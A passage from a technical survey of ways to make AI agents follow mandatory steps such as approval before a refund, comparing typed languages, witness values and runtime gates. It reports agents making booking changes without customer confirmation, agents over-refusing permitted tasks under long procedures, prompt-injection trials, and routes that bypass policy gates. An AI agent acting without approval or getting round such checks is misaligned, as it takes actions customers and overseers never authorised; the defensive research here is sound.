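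TACIT's guarantee does not cover three kinds of failure. The first is wrong answers, such as a correctly approved refund on the wrong order. The second is side channels, such as a program that reveals one bit of a secret by how long it runs. Side channels matter little for payments, because changing a program's running time does not move money. The third, external commands, matters more for a refund agent. Once a program starts another process, the only limit is a list of permitted commands, so an agent allowed to run a general download tool could send its own request to the bank.

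### Hidden constructors in ELBA

The bibliography agent that Zhou and colleagues built in ELBA is closer to a mandatory check, because it has to fetch an entry from DBLP before writing it. In outline, two function types enforce this order:

```
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

A DOI is a paper's permanent identifier, and `Trusted` is the type with the hidden constructor.

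In ELBA, a developer writes `agent` wherever the program needs a value, and the expected type limits what the model's code may do. If the expected type is a whole number, the code can calculate but cannot have effects. Suppose a user of an online calculator asks it to delete every file on the server and then compute a factorial. A program that did this would have the general input-output type `IO`, so it would fail to compile. The model's code can also call `agent`, for instance so that the model can look at a search result before deciding what to do, but the new call must fit the same effect type or a stricter one.

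Zhou and colleagues tested the bibliography agent on 100 topics and compared it with an ordinary agent that used the same model, Sonnet 5, and could search the web. A citation counted as hallucinated if its authors, year or DOI were wrong. ELBA's agent wrote 925 citations, none of them hallucinated, and the ordinary agent wrote 1,002, of which 19 were hallucinated. The difference is too large to be chance, but the types may not explain all of it. The ordinary agent had no DBLP functions, and DBLP may be a better source than web pages and memory. Testing a third agent with the DBLP functions but without the hidden constructor would have separated the two effects.

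Zhou and colleagues also prove a general theorem. If a property of tool calls, such as "every entry written came from DBLP", holds for every program of a given type in a typed language, it still holds after `agent` is added to the language. The proof replaces each `agent` call with an ordinary function that gets code from the model, type-checks it, and runs it only if it passes. This function is a program in the original language with the right type, so the property holds for it too. Because the model's code may call `agent` again, the proof starts at the deepest level of nesting and works upwards.

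The proof treats the model as an arbitrary function, so it applies equally to an honest model and a hostile one. It does have conditions:

- The original language must already enforce the property.
- The harness must check every generated program before running it.
- The surrounding application must be written in the same language.
- Nested `agent` calls must have a maximum depth.

The theorem therefore carries an existing guarantee over to agents but does not create one.

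### Forced injections and the cost of a strict policy

In their prompt injection tests, Zhou and colleagues used LIO, an existing Haskell library that labels data with its sources. After a program reads a web page, it can no longer do anything the page's owner could not do. The type checker forces every action to go through LIO, but LIO compares the labels while the program runs, so the results reflect both type checking and runtime checks.

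On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, all four models resisted all the injections even without a policy, so the standard attacks could not show whether the policy helped. Zhou and colleagues then simulated the worst case by modifying ELBA so that whenever a sub-agent received text containing an attack, the attack became the sub-agent's only instructions.

| Model | Injections resisted, with policy | Without policy | Tasks completed, with policy | Without policy |
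|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 735 of 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Opus 4.8 | 735 of 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT 5.4 | 735 of 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
| Sonnet 5 | 735 of 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

This is better evidence than the TACIT trials, because the models actually tried to carry out the attacks. AgentDojo had scored 29 runs as successful attacks for opening a fixed web address, but the researchers reviewed them by hand and found no violation. However, the policy also blocked legitimate actions, which reduced the share of tasks completed across the four models from 73% to 44%.

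CaMeL's own policies reduced the number of tasks it completed even more. With policies on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. Under the standard attacks, ELBA completed 40 to 52 of 105 and CaMeL completed 22 to 30. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because its agents call the model again after reading data, while CaMeL writes one program at the start.

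A system can also get strong results without static types. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe an untyped language that attaches a label to every value at run time, with security proofs checked in Lean. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They also found a weakness in CaMeL's run-time tracking. Suppose a program changes a public variable only if an account balance is low. If the variable stays the same, an observer can infer that the balance is not low. CaMeL misses this leak because it tracks only the branch that runs.

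A type checker can examine both branches of a conditional, which is an advantage for keeping secrets. This matters much less for a check before a payment, because a runtime gate only has to confirm that an approval happened on the branch that ran.

### Rejecting a whole program at once

In LACUNA, the code that the model writes to fill a hole runs only if all of it compiles. *LACUNA* gives the example of a program that subtracts 50 from a balance on its first line and returns text on its second, where the surrounding code expects a number. The compiler rejects the whole program, so the balance stays at 100. Python would run the first line and change the balance before any error appeared. The rule covers only errors that the compiler can find. A well-typed refund program can still send the money and then fail because the audit log is offline.

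The LACUNA team wrote roughly 400 test cases that combine existing code with a generated fragment. Some fragments should compile and return a particular value, while others contain mistakes that agents commonly make and should fail to compile. All the tests passed, which is evidence that LACUNA applies Scala's rules correctly, but the tests involve no model and no attacker.

The AgentDojo attacks succeeded slightly more often against LACUNA than against TACIT. Against LACUNA, 7 of 949 injections succeeded with gemini-2.5-pro and 1 of 949 with o4-mini-high. According to the paper, this happens because types limit a program to the capabilities its developer granted but do not stop an attacker from persuading the model to misuse one. A refund agent has the same weakness. If a customer's message persuades it to propose a refund to a stranger's account, the program still type-checks, and only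 the person who approves refunds can stop the payment.

### Whether typed code lowers task success

A shop might accept a small loss of performance in return for a guarantee, but it would return to ordinary tool calls if the loss were large. The EPFL studies compare type-checked programs with ordinary tool calls. Most of the comparisons use τ²-bench, a set of customer-service conversations with a simulated customer. The rest use SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems.

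| Study | Benchmark | Model | Tool calls | Typed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odersky and colleagues | τ²-bench, airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| | | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| | | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| | τ²-bench, retail | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| | | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| | | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| | SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |
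| *LACUNA* | τ²-bench, four domains | deepseek-v4-flash | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| | | gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 33.2% | 29.1% |

In TACIT, agents that wrote typed code did slightly better on every customer-service comparison but solved five fewer of the 300 software problems. These differences are small, though the customer-service results are averages over ten runs of each task. Odersky and colleagues suggest that structured return types and compiler errors give the model clearer signals.

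With deepseek-v4-flash, LACUNA scored 14 percentage points lower than tool calling. The paper calls this result "on par", but the gap is about 55 of the 392 tasks, too many to put down to chance.

Compiler errors do not explain the loss well. On retail tasks, the compiler rejected only 3.2% of gemini-3.1-flash-lite's programs, yet the model solved 43.9% of the tasks with typed code, compared with 52.6% with tool calls. On telecom tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of its programs, yet its score was only 0.9 points lower than with tool calls. Some of the loss may come from the way LACUNA turns each customer message into a new `agent` call, which an ordinary agent does not do. The experiment changed the types and the conversation structure together, so it can't separate their effects.

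Retries were rare in the other two harnesses. In TACIT, between 0.32% and 7.93% of programs needed one, depending on the model and domain, and those programs usually compiled after one or two more attempts. A common mistake was writing a price such as $50 in an interpolated Scala string, where a dollar sign marks a variable. ELBA averaged 0.13 retries per run, and only 7 of 2,688 runs exceeded the retry limit.

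An independent study, *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 models on 309 tasks, comparing code that called typed Python functions with ordinary tool calls. Eleven models did at least as well with code. The other three, all older, scored 20 to 27 points lower with code, mostly because they wrote line breaks in a form Python could not read. The functions only recorded their arguments, and no type checker examined the programs, so the study does not measure how type-checking affects performance. Its results suggest that writing code is no longer much of a handicap for recent models.

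In ELBA, blocking actions reduced task completion far more than requiring typed programs did. With no policy and no attack, the agents still wrote type-checked Haskell and completed 14 to 18 of the 21 Slack tasks, about as many as CaMeL without policies. Similarly, the effect of a mandatory check on a refund agent's task completion will probably depend on how often the check refuses legitimate refunds.

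Setup seems to take a moderate amount of code. TACIT's reusable library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the typed functions for the airline and retail shops add a few hundred lines per shop.

### From trusted data to mandatory steps

These experiments mostly test where data may come from, where it may go and what a program may access. They do not test whether an agent can skip a step. In the τ²-bench comparison, TACIT gave the model this function:

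```
def cancelReservation(reservationId: String): Reservation
```

The airline's policy requires the customer to confirm a cancellation first, but the cancellation function accepts any text as a reservation number. A program that cancels without asking would compile, and the instruction to ask appears only in the prompt. The benchmark scores therefore show that models can do the job in typed code, but they don't show that the types make models follow the procedure.

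ELBA's hidden constructor can enforce the procedure with little change. A refund library in Haskell could look like this:

```
module Refunds (Refund, Approved, RefundIO, propose, approve, pay) where

data Approved = MkApproved Refund      -- constructor not exported

propose :: Claim -> Money -> RefundIO Refund
approve :: Refund -> RefundIO (Maybe Approved)
pay     :: Approved -> RefundIO Receipt
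```

`Maybe` means that `approve` returns either an approval or nothing. The harness requires the agent's program to have the type `RefundIO ()`, and this one does:

```
do refund <- propose claim 20
   answer <- approve refund
   case answer of
     Just ok -> pay ok >> return ()
     Nothing -> return ()
```

`Approved` is the same witness value as in the Rust version, so a program that skips `approve` also fails to compile here. If the library is correct, Zhou and colleagues' theorem extends properties like "no payment without an earlier successful approval" to agents.

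The library does not prevent a second payment, because `pay ok >> pay ok` also compiles. Zhou and colleagues list single-use approvals, based on linear types, as a possible extension of ELBA. Marking `pay` as linear would not be enough. Haskell attaches linearity to functions rather than to data types, so a linear `pay` must use its argument once, but its caller can still call it twice with the same approval. `approve` would have to pass the approval to a function that must itself use it only once. Otherwise, the bank still has to reject repeated approval numbers.

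The expected type can also enforce a final step, such as replying to the customer. A program of type `RefundIO ()` may stop at any point, since `()` carries no information. If the harness instead requires `RefundIO CaseClosed`, and only the function that sends the reply can create a `CaseClosed`, a program that pays and then stops no longer compiles. The harness has to evaluate the returned value to rule out `undefined`, and crashes and endless loops can still prevent the reply. The type also requires only one reply per program, so the same approach would not ensure one audit entry for each of several payments.

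A language called ETAS handles order more directly. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, use the example of an agent that proposes changes to a code repository. One line requires an approval request before any change:

```
spec ApprovedApply = Approval.request >> Repo.apply;
```

The compiler determines which sequences of requests a program can make, including those of any agents it delegates to. If it can't tell whether a program obeys the rule, it leaves a monitor to check at run time. Moving the change before the approval request breaks the rule even though the program's types stay the same. Tan and colleagues report no mismatches between expected and actual behaviour in their own compiler tests and coding scenarios.

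The ETAS rule is weaker than a witness value because it only requires the *first* change to come after *some* approval request. A program could ask about one change and then make ten, or make a change after the person has refused. The example program tests the answer with a separate if-statement, and the host system checks consent again before it writes anything. With an `Approved` value, a program that was refused would have no such value to pass on. The advantage of the ETAS rule is that developers can add it without changing the functions' signatures.

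Meijer, in *Guardians of the Agents*, proposes having the model write a complete plan before it reads any data, so that text in an email or a customer's message cannot add a step. A verifier then checks the plan against stated conditions, and the system runs the plan only if it passes. Meijer shows how easily a condition can be too weak. If it requires only that two specific text files be gone, a plan that deletes every text file satisfies it. The condition must also require that all other files stay unchanged. Likewise, "this customer has received the refund" would allow a plan that refunds everyone. Meijer notes that nobody had formally measured how planning in advance affects task success.

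The researchers could test a mandatory step directly on the airline tasks by changing `cancelReservation` to accept only a `Confirmed` value, then counting unconfirmed cancellations and completed tasks. The difficult part would be creating that value, because the harness has to recognise a yes in the customer's own words. Sikaroudi tested the same confirmation rule with Concordat's runtime gate.

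## Experiments with protocols enforced around the agent's tool calls

When an agent emits tool calls, the harness has to enforce the order of steps while the conversation runs. Concordat does this with a state machine and no static types. Symbiont, an agent runtime written in Rust, does use typestate, but applies it to the harness's own code.

### A protocol declared on the agent's class

In Concordat, a developer writes the agent as a Python class and marks each tool with the state in which it is legal and the state it leads to. From these marks the library builds a protocol. In Sikaroudi's definition, a protocol has finitely many states and actions. Every conversation begins in the state *s*₀ and should end in one of the final states, *F*. Given a state and an action, the transition relation *δ* lists the states that may come next, and an action is legal wherever *δ* has an entry for it.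 This is the protocol of the refund agent, whose final states are `refunded` and `denied`:

| State | Legal action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| `start` | `verify_identity` | `verified` or `denied` |
| `verified` | `propose_refund` | `awaiting_approval` |
| `awaiting_approval` | `approve_refund`, which only a person can decide | `refunded` or `denied` |

Concordat checks the protocol when Python loads the class. It requires that every state can be reached from the start and can lead to a final state. If a developer misspells `verified` in one of the marks, this creates a state that can't be reached, so the class fails to load before any customer arrives.

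Concordat offers the model only the tools that are legal in the current state, so it turns off parallel tool calls. Two calls in one turn would both be based on the state before either had run. In the first live test, a model stopped relying on an earlier result because the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list. Sikaroudi then added a note to the prompt explaining that tools appear step by step.

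Concordat also splits an agent's budget when the agent hands work to another, much as Roberg's linear `Budget` does, but at run time. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount to another agent. A linear type alone would not have caught this, since the program used each budget only once, but a type that excludes negative numbers would have.

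### A subclass that skips the approval

Teams often write one base agent and let others extend it. A subclass could add a shortcut such as this one:

```
class FastRefundAgent(RefundAgent):
    @tool(when="start", then="refunded")
    def instant_refund(self, amount): ...
```

Concordat rejects this class as soon as Python loads it. The library explores every path through the subclass and, along each one, tracks the set *K* of states the parent agent could be in after the same steps, ignoring steps the parent does not have. The subclass begins in `start`, with *K* = {`start`}. The `instant_refund` step moves the subclass to `refunded`, but *K* stays the same because the parent has no such step. The check fails because `refunded` is one of the parent's states but is not in *K*. The error message names the shortcut and lists the three steps by which `RefundAgent` reaches `refunded`. Concordat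 also rejects a subclass that turns the person's decision into an ordinary tool.

Like a type checker, this test runs before any conversation and covers every path, but it compares only the names and order of the steps. If the new tool paid the customer in its body and then led back to `start`, *K* would contain `start` throughout, so the subclass would be safe by Sikaroudi's definition. A subclass could also override `verify_identity` with a version that always returns true. To prevent the payment in the first example, the function that moves the money has to require evidence of approval, as `pay` does in the Rust version.

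### Customers who refuse to say yes

Sikaroudi compared Concordat with the standard agent on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, the family of customer-service tests that includes τ²-bench. The airline's policy requires an explicit yes before any change to the database. The protocol for these tasks has two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". The model always has the lookup tools, but it gets the tools that change bookings only in "confirmed". A customer message that contains a yes moves the protocol to "confirmed", and any other message returns it to "chatting".

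Neither agent broke the rule in 50 tasks with Claude Haiku 5.5 when the customers were cooperative, as they usually are in τ-bench. Sikaroudi then told the simulated customers to be in a hurry. They complained without saying yes the first time the agent asked for confirmation and agreed only if it asked again, so an agent could still complete every task by asking twice.

| Model | Agent | Runs passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
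|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The standard agent's violations are real. Sikaroudi read the customer message that preceded each of 49 of the flagged changes. In 47 cases, the customer had pushed back or had not confirmed anything. In the other two, the customer had said "go ahead" without using the word "yes".

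Concordat's result of zero unconfirmed changes is partly true by definition, as Sikaroudi acknowledges. The experiment counts a change as unconfirmed if the customer's latest message has no explicit yes, and the gate makes the booking tools available only if that message has one. As long as the code works, the count must be zero. In an earlier run, the gate also accepted "proceed" and "go ahead", and one of the changes it allowed counts as unconfirmed under the stricter definition.

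The gate also checks less than a witness value would. As Sikaroudi describes the protocol, once the customer says yes, the booking tools stay available until the customer's next message, so one yes can authorize several changes, including some the agent never described. An `ApprovedRefund`, by contrast, contains the refund the person approved and can be used only once.

The differences in task success are small enough to be due to chance. With Haiku, 13 runs passed only with the standard agent. In 11 of these, Concordat's agent transferred the customer to a human after repeated refusals, while the standard agent made the change without the customer's confirmation. Sikaroudi then added instructions to restate the change and ask again. With gpt-4.1 and these instructions, Concordat's agent transferred 7 customers and the standard agent transferred 11. Because the model and the instructions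 changed together, either could explain the improvement.

τ-bench itself missed most of the violations. It mainly compares the final database with the expected one, and a customer who says "just do it" usually does want the change. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and the benchmark gave 8 of them full marks. A company that judges its agent by outcomes alone could therefore miss most of the skipped confirmations.

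### Symbiont's four phases

Concordat's guarantee depends on the harness using Concordat for every call. Symbiont's designer wanted the compiler to establish that part. Wanger (2026), in *Typestate-Enforced Agent Loops*, describes a harness in which code that sends a tool call to execution without a policy check does not compile. In the published source of Symbi's runtime, version 1.14.3, the agent's loop has a type parameter for its phase. Each phase has one method that leads to the next, shown here in shortened form:

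```
AgentLoop<Reasoning>        produce_output(self, model)    → AgentLoop<PolicyCheck>
AgentLoop<PolicyCheck>      check_policy(self, gate)       → AgentLoop<ToolDispatching>
AgentLoop<ToolDispatching>  dispatch_tools(self, executor) → AgentLoop<Observing>
AgentLoop<Observing>        observe_results(self)          → AgentLoop<Reasoning> or the end
```

Suppose the model requests a refund. In `produce_output`, the runtime turns the request into a value of type `ProposedAction`. In `check_policy`, the runtime tests whether the arguments have the form the tool declares, then passes the action to the policy gate. The gate can allow the action, deny it with a reason, or replace it with another. `dispatch_tools` runs whatever the gate allowed, and `observe_results` passes the results to the next round.

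Each method takes ownership of the loop, just as `approve` takes ownership of a refund. Private fields prevent outside code from building a loop that is already in the dispatching phase. Code that holds an `AgentLoop` therefore cannot dispatch tools without first calling `check_policy`, and it cannot swap the action between the two calls. The *Typestate Agent Runner* in bob_runtime, another Rust library, uses the same idea and lets a program pause for approval before a tool runs.

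Wanger tests these properties with compile-fail tests, which pass only if the compiler rejects a faulty program with the expected error. An early version of the preprint had five such tests, and a later one has nine. These tests are better evidence than four functions in the source file whose names begin with `_prove`. Those functions contain only comments about which calls are impossible, so they would compile even if the calls were possible.

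### What the types leave open

`check_policy` accepts any gate that implements the right interface. The first example in Symbiont's *Reasoning Loop Guide* installs one that allows every action, which the guide elsewhere labels as for development and testing. A harness with that gate compiles, goes through all four phases and refuses nothing. ADK, another toolkit for building agents, also has a policy engine for prototypes that permits every tool call. According to the documentation for Symbiont's *symbi 1.14.1*, the gate in its standard commands has refused actions by default since a security audit of version 1.13.0. The guide for version 1.8.0 already describes the typed phases, so the safer default came from the audit rather than from the typed phases.

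Proposed and approved actions also share one type. The list that comes out of `check_policy` has the name `approved_actions`, but its elements are still `ProposedAction` values. If a maintainer of the runtime mistakenly added denied actions to that list, the compiler would not object. Code outside the runtime has a shorter route, because the executor that runs the tools has a public method that takes the same type:

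```
executor.execute_actions(&[payment], &config, &breakers).await
```

Going by the published signatures, this line compiles and skips all four phases. Wanger claims that the policy gate precedes tool dispatch in any program that type-checks against the runtime's public interface. The claim holds for programs that dispatch through `AgentLoop`, but it is too strong for the interface as a whole. A witness value would close this route:

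```
pub struct ApprovedAction { action: ProposedAction }   // private field

fn execute_actions(&self, actions: &[ApprovedAction], ...) -> Vec<Observation>
```

If `check_policy` were the only function that could create an `ApprovedAction`, the direct call would be a type error, and so would adding a denied action to the approved list.

The typed phases also don't account for how actions in the same turn affect each other. `check_policy` evaluates all of a turn's actions before any of them runs, and the executor then runs the allowed ones in parallel. For example, a shop might limit refunds to $100 a day, with a gate that reads the day's total from the database. If the model requests the day's first two refunds in one turn, at $80 each, the gate reads a total of zero both times and allows both. Concordat avoids this by turning parallel calls off, and a Symbiont gate could avoid it by keeping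 its own running total.

### Who refused the forbidden calls

Wanger also ran nine hosted models through 874 adversarial trials. The models attempted 263 forbidden tool calls, and Symbiont stopped all of them before execution. Across all the experiments, Cedar, the policy engine behind the gate, made 642 refusals, and the executor made another 34. All these refusals happened at run time, after compilation. On ordinary tasks, Cedar refused nothing for eight of the nine models. Wanger attributes the refusals for the ninth, gpt-oss-20b, to the model misunderstanding what it was allowed to do.

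A later version of the preprint includes an ablation, which removes one layer of protection at a time. With Cedar switched off, every call to a tool outside the agent's permitted set got past the policy layer. The executor, which checks each tool's name against its own list, still blocked 219 such calls. The typed phases could not make up for the missing policy, because they only ensure that the harness calls the gate. Removing the typed phases and keeping Cedar on would probably not have changed any results, since the phases matter only when somebody writes or edits the harness.

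| Property | What enforces it in Symbiont |
|---|---|
| The loop calls `check_policy` before `dispatch_tools` | The compiler |
| Outside code cannot swap an action between those calls | The compiler |
| Only actions the gate allowed enter the approved list | The code inside `check_policy` |
| The gate refuses a forbidden call | The policy, as Cedar evaluates it at run time |
| A tool does what its name suggests | The tool's own code |

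Wanger does not claim that the gate fixes mistakes in policies, prevents prompt injection or performs better than runtime interception. In the preprint's measurements, the gate took only 30 to 95 microseconds per call, but a gate in an untyped harness could be just as fast.

### Gates with no typed phases

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added gates to the airline domain of τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the airline's policy forbids. With gpt-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without an error message. Each gate is a short Python function that reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows or rejects the call. One gate blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flown segments permit it.

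With four gates, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 new runs per condition gave almost the same gain. The improvement was mainly on tasks where a gate had rejected something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the remaining tasks could be due to chance. The agent solved 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%. A mandatory check can therefore help an agent succeed, because a forbidden cancellation also makes the task fail. The stronger model gpt-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test and treat the result as suggestive.

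These experiments did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well. It could hardly have done so in one task, because the customer lies about the facts to get a cancellation, whereas the gate reads the booking itself. The agent solved this task in all 16 attempts with gates, while no configuration without gates solved it more than once in 16 attempts.

Reddy and colleagues also compared each rejection with the benchmark's correct solution, to see whether the gates were any good:

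| Gate | Rejections | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Is the booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 |
| Has the agent read the record before changing it? | 90 | 70 |
| Does the change respect the baggage allowance? | 42 | 2 |
| Does the number of passengers stay the same? | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, each time blocking a legitimate change. Using types to make the gate unavoidable would have blocked the same changes. Only the cancellation gate clearly helped, since removing any of the others did not lower the success rate.

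If a gate crashes, the harness allows the call, so that a bug in a gate does not block legitimate work. With a witness value, a crash blocks the call by default. If `approve` crashes, it returns no `ApprovedRefund`, so a developer who wanted the payment to go ahead anyway would have to write code that creates one, and a reviewer could find that code.

The gates did not improve results in τ²-bench's retail shop, where the tools already check many of their own conditions. The agent passed 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 with them. That difference could be chance, although a bug in one gate did block corrected retries that the tool would have accepted. Reddy and colleagues recommend leaving out the gate in such cases or putting the rule inside the tool. Putting it inside the tool is probably the best choice for a check that needs only current data, such as whether a ticket is refundable,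 because every call to the tool then runs the check. But when a person gives an approval at an earlier step, the harness has to carry it to the payment as a stored state or a witness value.

Adding a gate can take very little code. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a gate for the same airline that overrides only one method, which every tool call in τ²-bench goes through. Without the gate, the model Qwen3-235B made at least one wrongful change in 54 of 100 conversations. The gate checks only tools that the benchmark labels as writing to the database, so it would miss a tool that writes but isn't labeled that way.

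### Contracts over a whole conversation

Most of the airline gates need only the proposed call and the database. "Approval before refund" also depends on what happened earlier. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write such rules in a temporal logic for finite sequences of actions. In their system, ContrAgent, the refund rules could look like this:

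```
¬refund U approval              an approval occurs, and no refund comes before it
G(refund → amount ≤ 42)         every refund is at most $42
G(refund → F confirmation)      a confirmation follows every refund
```

`G` means "always", `F` means "eventually" and `U` means "until". ContrAgent checks each rule with its own small automaton and keeps running totals outside the automata. Ten independent checks need ten small automata, whereas one protocol that recorded every combination would need 1,024 states. If the agent proposes a $50 refund after an approval, the call breaks the second rule, so ContrAgent rejects it before it runs and returns the reason to the model. The first rule shares the ETAS rule's weakness, which is that one approval covers every later refund in the session.

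The third rule requires a confirmation after the payment. The agent can still send it while the conversation continues, so the rule cannot be definitely broken before the conversation ends. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of anything still outstanding and records a failure if the agent does not act. Developers can instead write `G(refund → X confirmation)`, where `X` means "the next action". ContrAgent then rejects every other action until the agent sends the confirmation. This rule is stricter than anything Rust's affine types can express, but the agent can still stop without sending the confirmation, as the theory of session monitors predicts.

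Xiao and colleagues tested enforcement on SOPBench, which gives an agent a written procedure to follow in seven customer-service settings. They ran gemini-2.5-flash on 40 tasks per setting. In the table, "success" is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that ended in a correct refusal.

| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
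| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

ContrAgent's safety score partly follows from the experiment's design, as Concordat's did, because Xiao and colleagues generated the contracts from the same procedures that define the correct answers. The success score is more informative. Agents that had the procedure in their prompt refused many tasks it allowed, and refused more often as the procedure grew. Their success rate fell from 87% on the simplest procedures to 18% on those with ten or more constraints, while ContrAgent's stayed at 77% or above. With the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite, safety fell to 45% with prompting but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent.

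Grading recorded conversations with the same contracts confirms that an agent can score well on outcomes while breaking the required procedure. On τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 solved between 25% and 60% of the tasks in each of three domains on all four attempts, but it never solved a task all four times without breaking a rule. Almost all its successful conversations broke the rule against combining text for the customer with a tool call. That matters less than cancelling something without the customer's confirmation, so the result sounds worse than it is.

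### Whether a runtime gate is enough

The argument for relying on a runtime gate is that the model can send requests but cannot edit the harness. If every request goes through one dispatch method, as in τ²-bench, one gate in that method covers them all, and a type checker adds no protection against the model. A runtime gate also works in Python, can read live data, and can get a new policy without a rebuild. The experiments support this view, since Concordat, ContrAgent and the airline gates all refused forbidden calls in harnesses without typed phases, and Symbiont's own refusals came from its policy engine and its executor.

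The argument for static types is that they catch developers' mistakes. A gate checks only the tool calls that the harness's developers route through it. In Zeph's *policy_gate.rs* (2026), part of another Rust agent, the gate is a wrapper around the component that runs the tools. The wrapped and unwrapped components implement the same interface, so if a developer forgets the wrapper, the program still compiles and passes its ordinary tests but applies no policy. In Symbiont, forgetting `check_policy` causes a compile error.

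Zeph's file also has rules that exist only as comments, which the compiler cannot enforce. Under one of these rules, callers who want to limit an agent's trust level should not use a particular method, because it would undo limits already in place. According to two other comments, older methods bypass the policy, but the code rejects every call to those methods. This mismatch is harmless, but it would not be if the comments described the calls as rejected and the code let them bypass the policy. *Can Rust Make Unsafe AI Agent Actions Unrepresentable?* argues for types using another rule that exists only as a comment, which is to call `validate()` before `persist()`.

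Both arguments depend on every route to the payment passing through the check. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that approval controls in widely used agent frameworks did not reliably hold back side effects. A gate outside the framework did, if every effect went through it. Types can help ensure this inside one codebase. Outside it, the shop has to give the bank's credentials only to the gate.

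How much types add therefore depends on how many routes lead to a payment. In a small harness with one dispatch method, a developer can confirm that the gate is there by reading the code, and a single test can detect its removal. A larger system may also start payments from a scheduler, an incoming web request or another agent. A developer could leave the gate out of any new route, and the compiler checks all of them on every build. The documentation for Symbiont's *symbi 1.15.1* recommends building production agents in Rust because clients in JavaScript or Python can verify these properties only after a request has reached the runtime. Earlier errors are easier for the developer to fix, but the customer's money is just as safe with a later check, as long as the runtime refuses the request before paying.

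The two approaches are easy to combine. A runtime gate can check each call and return an `ApprovedAction` if it passes, and every function that moves money can require one. This adds little work, because the type is defined once and the compiler then enforces the requirement.

None of these experiments measures how much static types help developers, because none compares a harness with typed phases to the same harness without them. A direct test would ask programmers or coding agents to add a new payment route to a typed harness and to an untyped one, then count the routes that skip the gate. It would also have to record what they do when the compiler rejects their code, because a cast or a gate that allows everything removes the error just as a real check does.

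## Repository studies of programmers bypassing type checks

When a compiler rejects payment code because the approval is missing, the programmer can add the approval or use an escape hatch to get around the check. Public code repositories show how often programmers use escape hatches in general, but rarely what they were trying to bypass.

### How often hatches appear

The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* counts `unsafe` across Rust's public package registry. *Breaking Type Safety in Go* (Costa, Mujahid and colleagues, 2020) searches popular projects for Go's `unsafe` package, which lets programs convert between otherwise incompatible types. *To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner and Merkel) counts `any` in TypeScript applications. *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (Evans, Campbell and Soffa, 2020) mainly studies Rust but also cites an analysis of Java by Mastrangelo and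 colleagues. For Python, *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (2025) cites an earlier count of `Any`.

| Language and hatch | Sample | Date | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust, `unsafe` | About 127,000 packages | May 2024 | Packages that use it | 19.1% |
| Go, `unsafe` | 2,438 popular projects | October 2019 | Projects that use it in their own code | 24.3% |
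| Java, unsafe API | A large collection of compiled code | 2015 | Code that depends on it | 25% |
| TypeScript, `any` | 305 applications | 2021 | Individual uses | 79,735 |
| Python, `Any` | 19 projects | Before 2025 | Uses across all revisions | Over 12,000 |

The Java figure leaves out reflection, which is more common. Landman, Serebrenik and Vinju (2017) concluded that code analysis tools cannot ignore reflection in 78% of the Java projects in their study. The TypeScript figure is also low, because the linter reported only the `any` types that programmers wrote explicitly. It missed those that come from functions such as `JSON.parse`, as well as type assertions and suppression comments. A count of Python's `Any` also omits `# type: ignore` comments.

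There are enough counts of unsafe code in Rust to show a trend. Astrauskas, Matheja and colleagues (2020) examined more than 31,000 packages, and Reid's *How do programmers use unsafe Rust?* reports that 75% of them used no unsafe code. *Is unsafe an Achilles' Heel?* (2023) searched the text of every package in the registry.

| Date | Packages examined | Share using `unsafe` | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
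| September 2018 | 15,097 | 29.4% | Evans and colleagues |
| 2020 | Over 31,000 | About 25% | Astrauskas and colleagues |
| January 2023 | 103,516 | 20.8% | *Is unsafe an Achilles' Heel?* |
| May 2024 | About 127,000 | 19.1% | Rust Foundation |

The share of packages using `unsafe` fell by about a third, but their number rose from roughly 4,400 to 24,362. Newer packages that never needed it probably explain most of the fall, since older ones changed little. When Evans and colleagues compared the most downloaded packages ten months apart, 82% had the same number of unsafe blocks, 10% had more and 8% had fewer. The counts also used different methods. For example, the 2018 count left out packages that did not compile.

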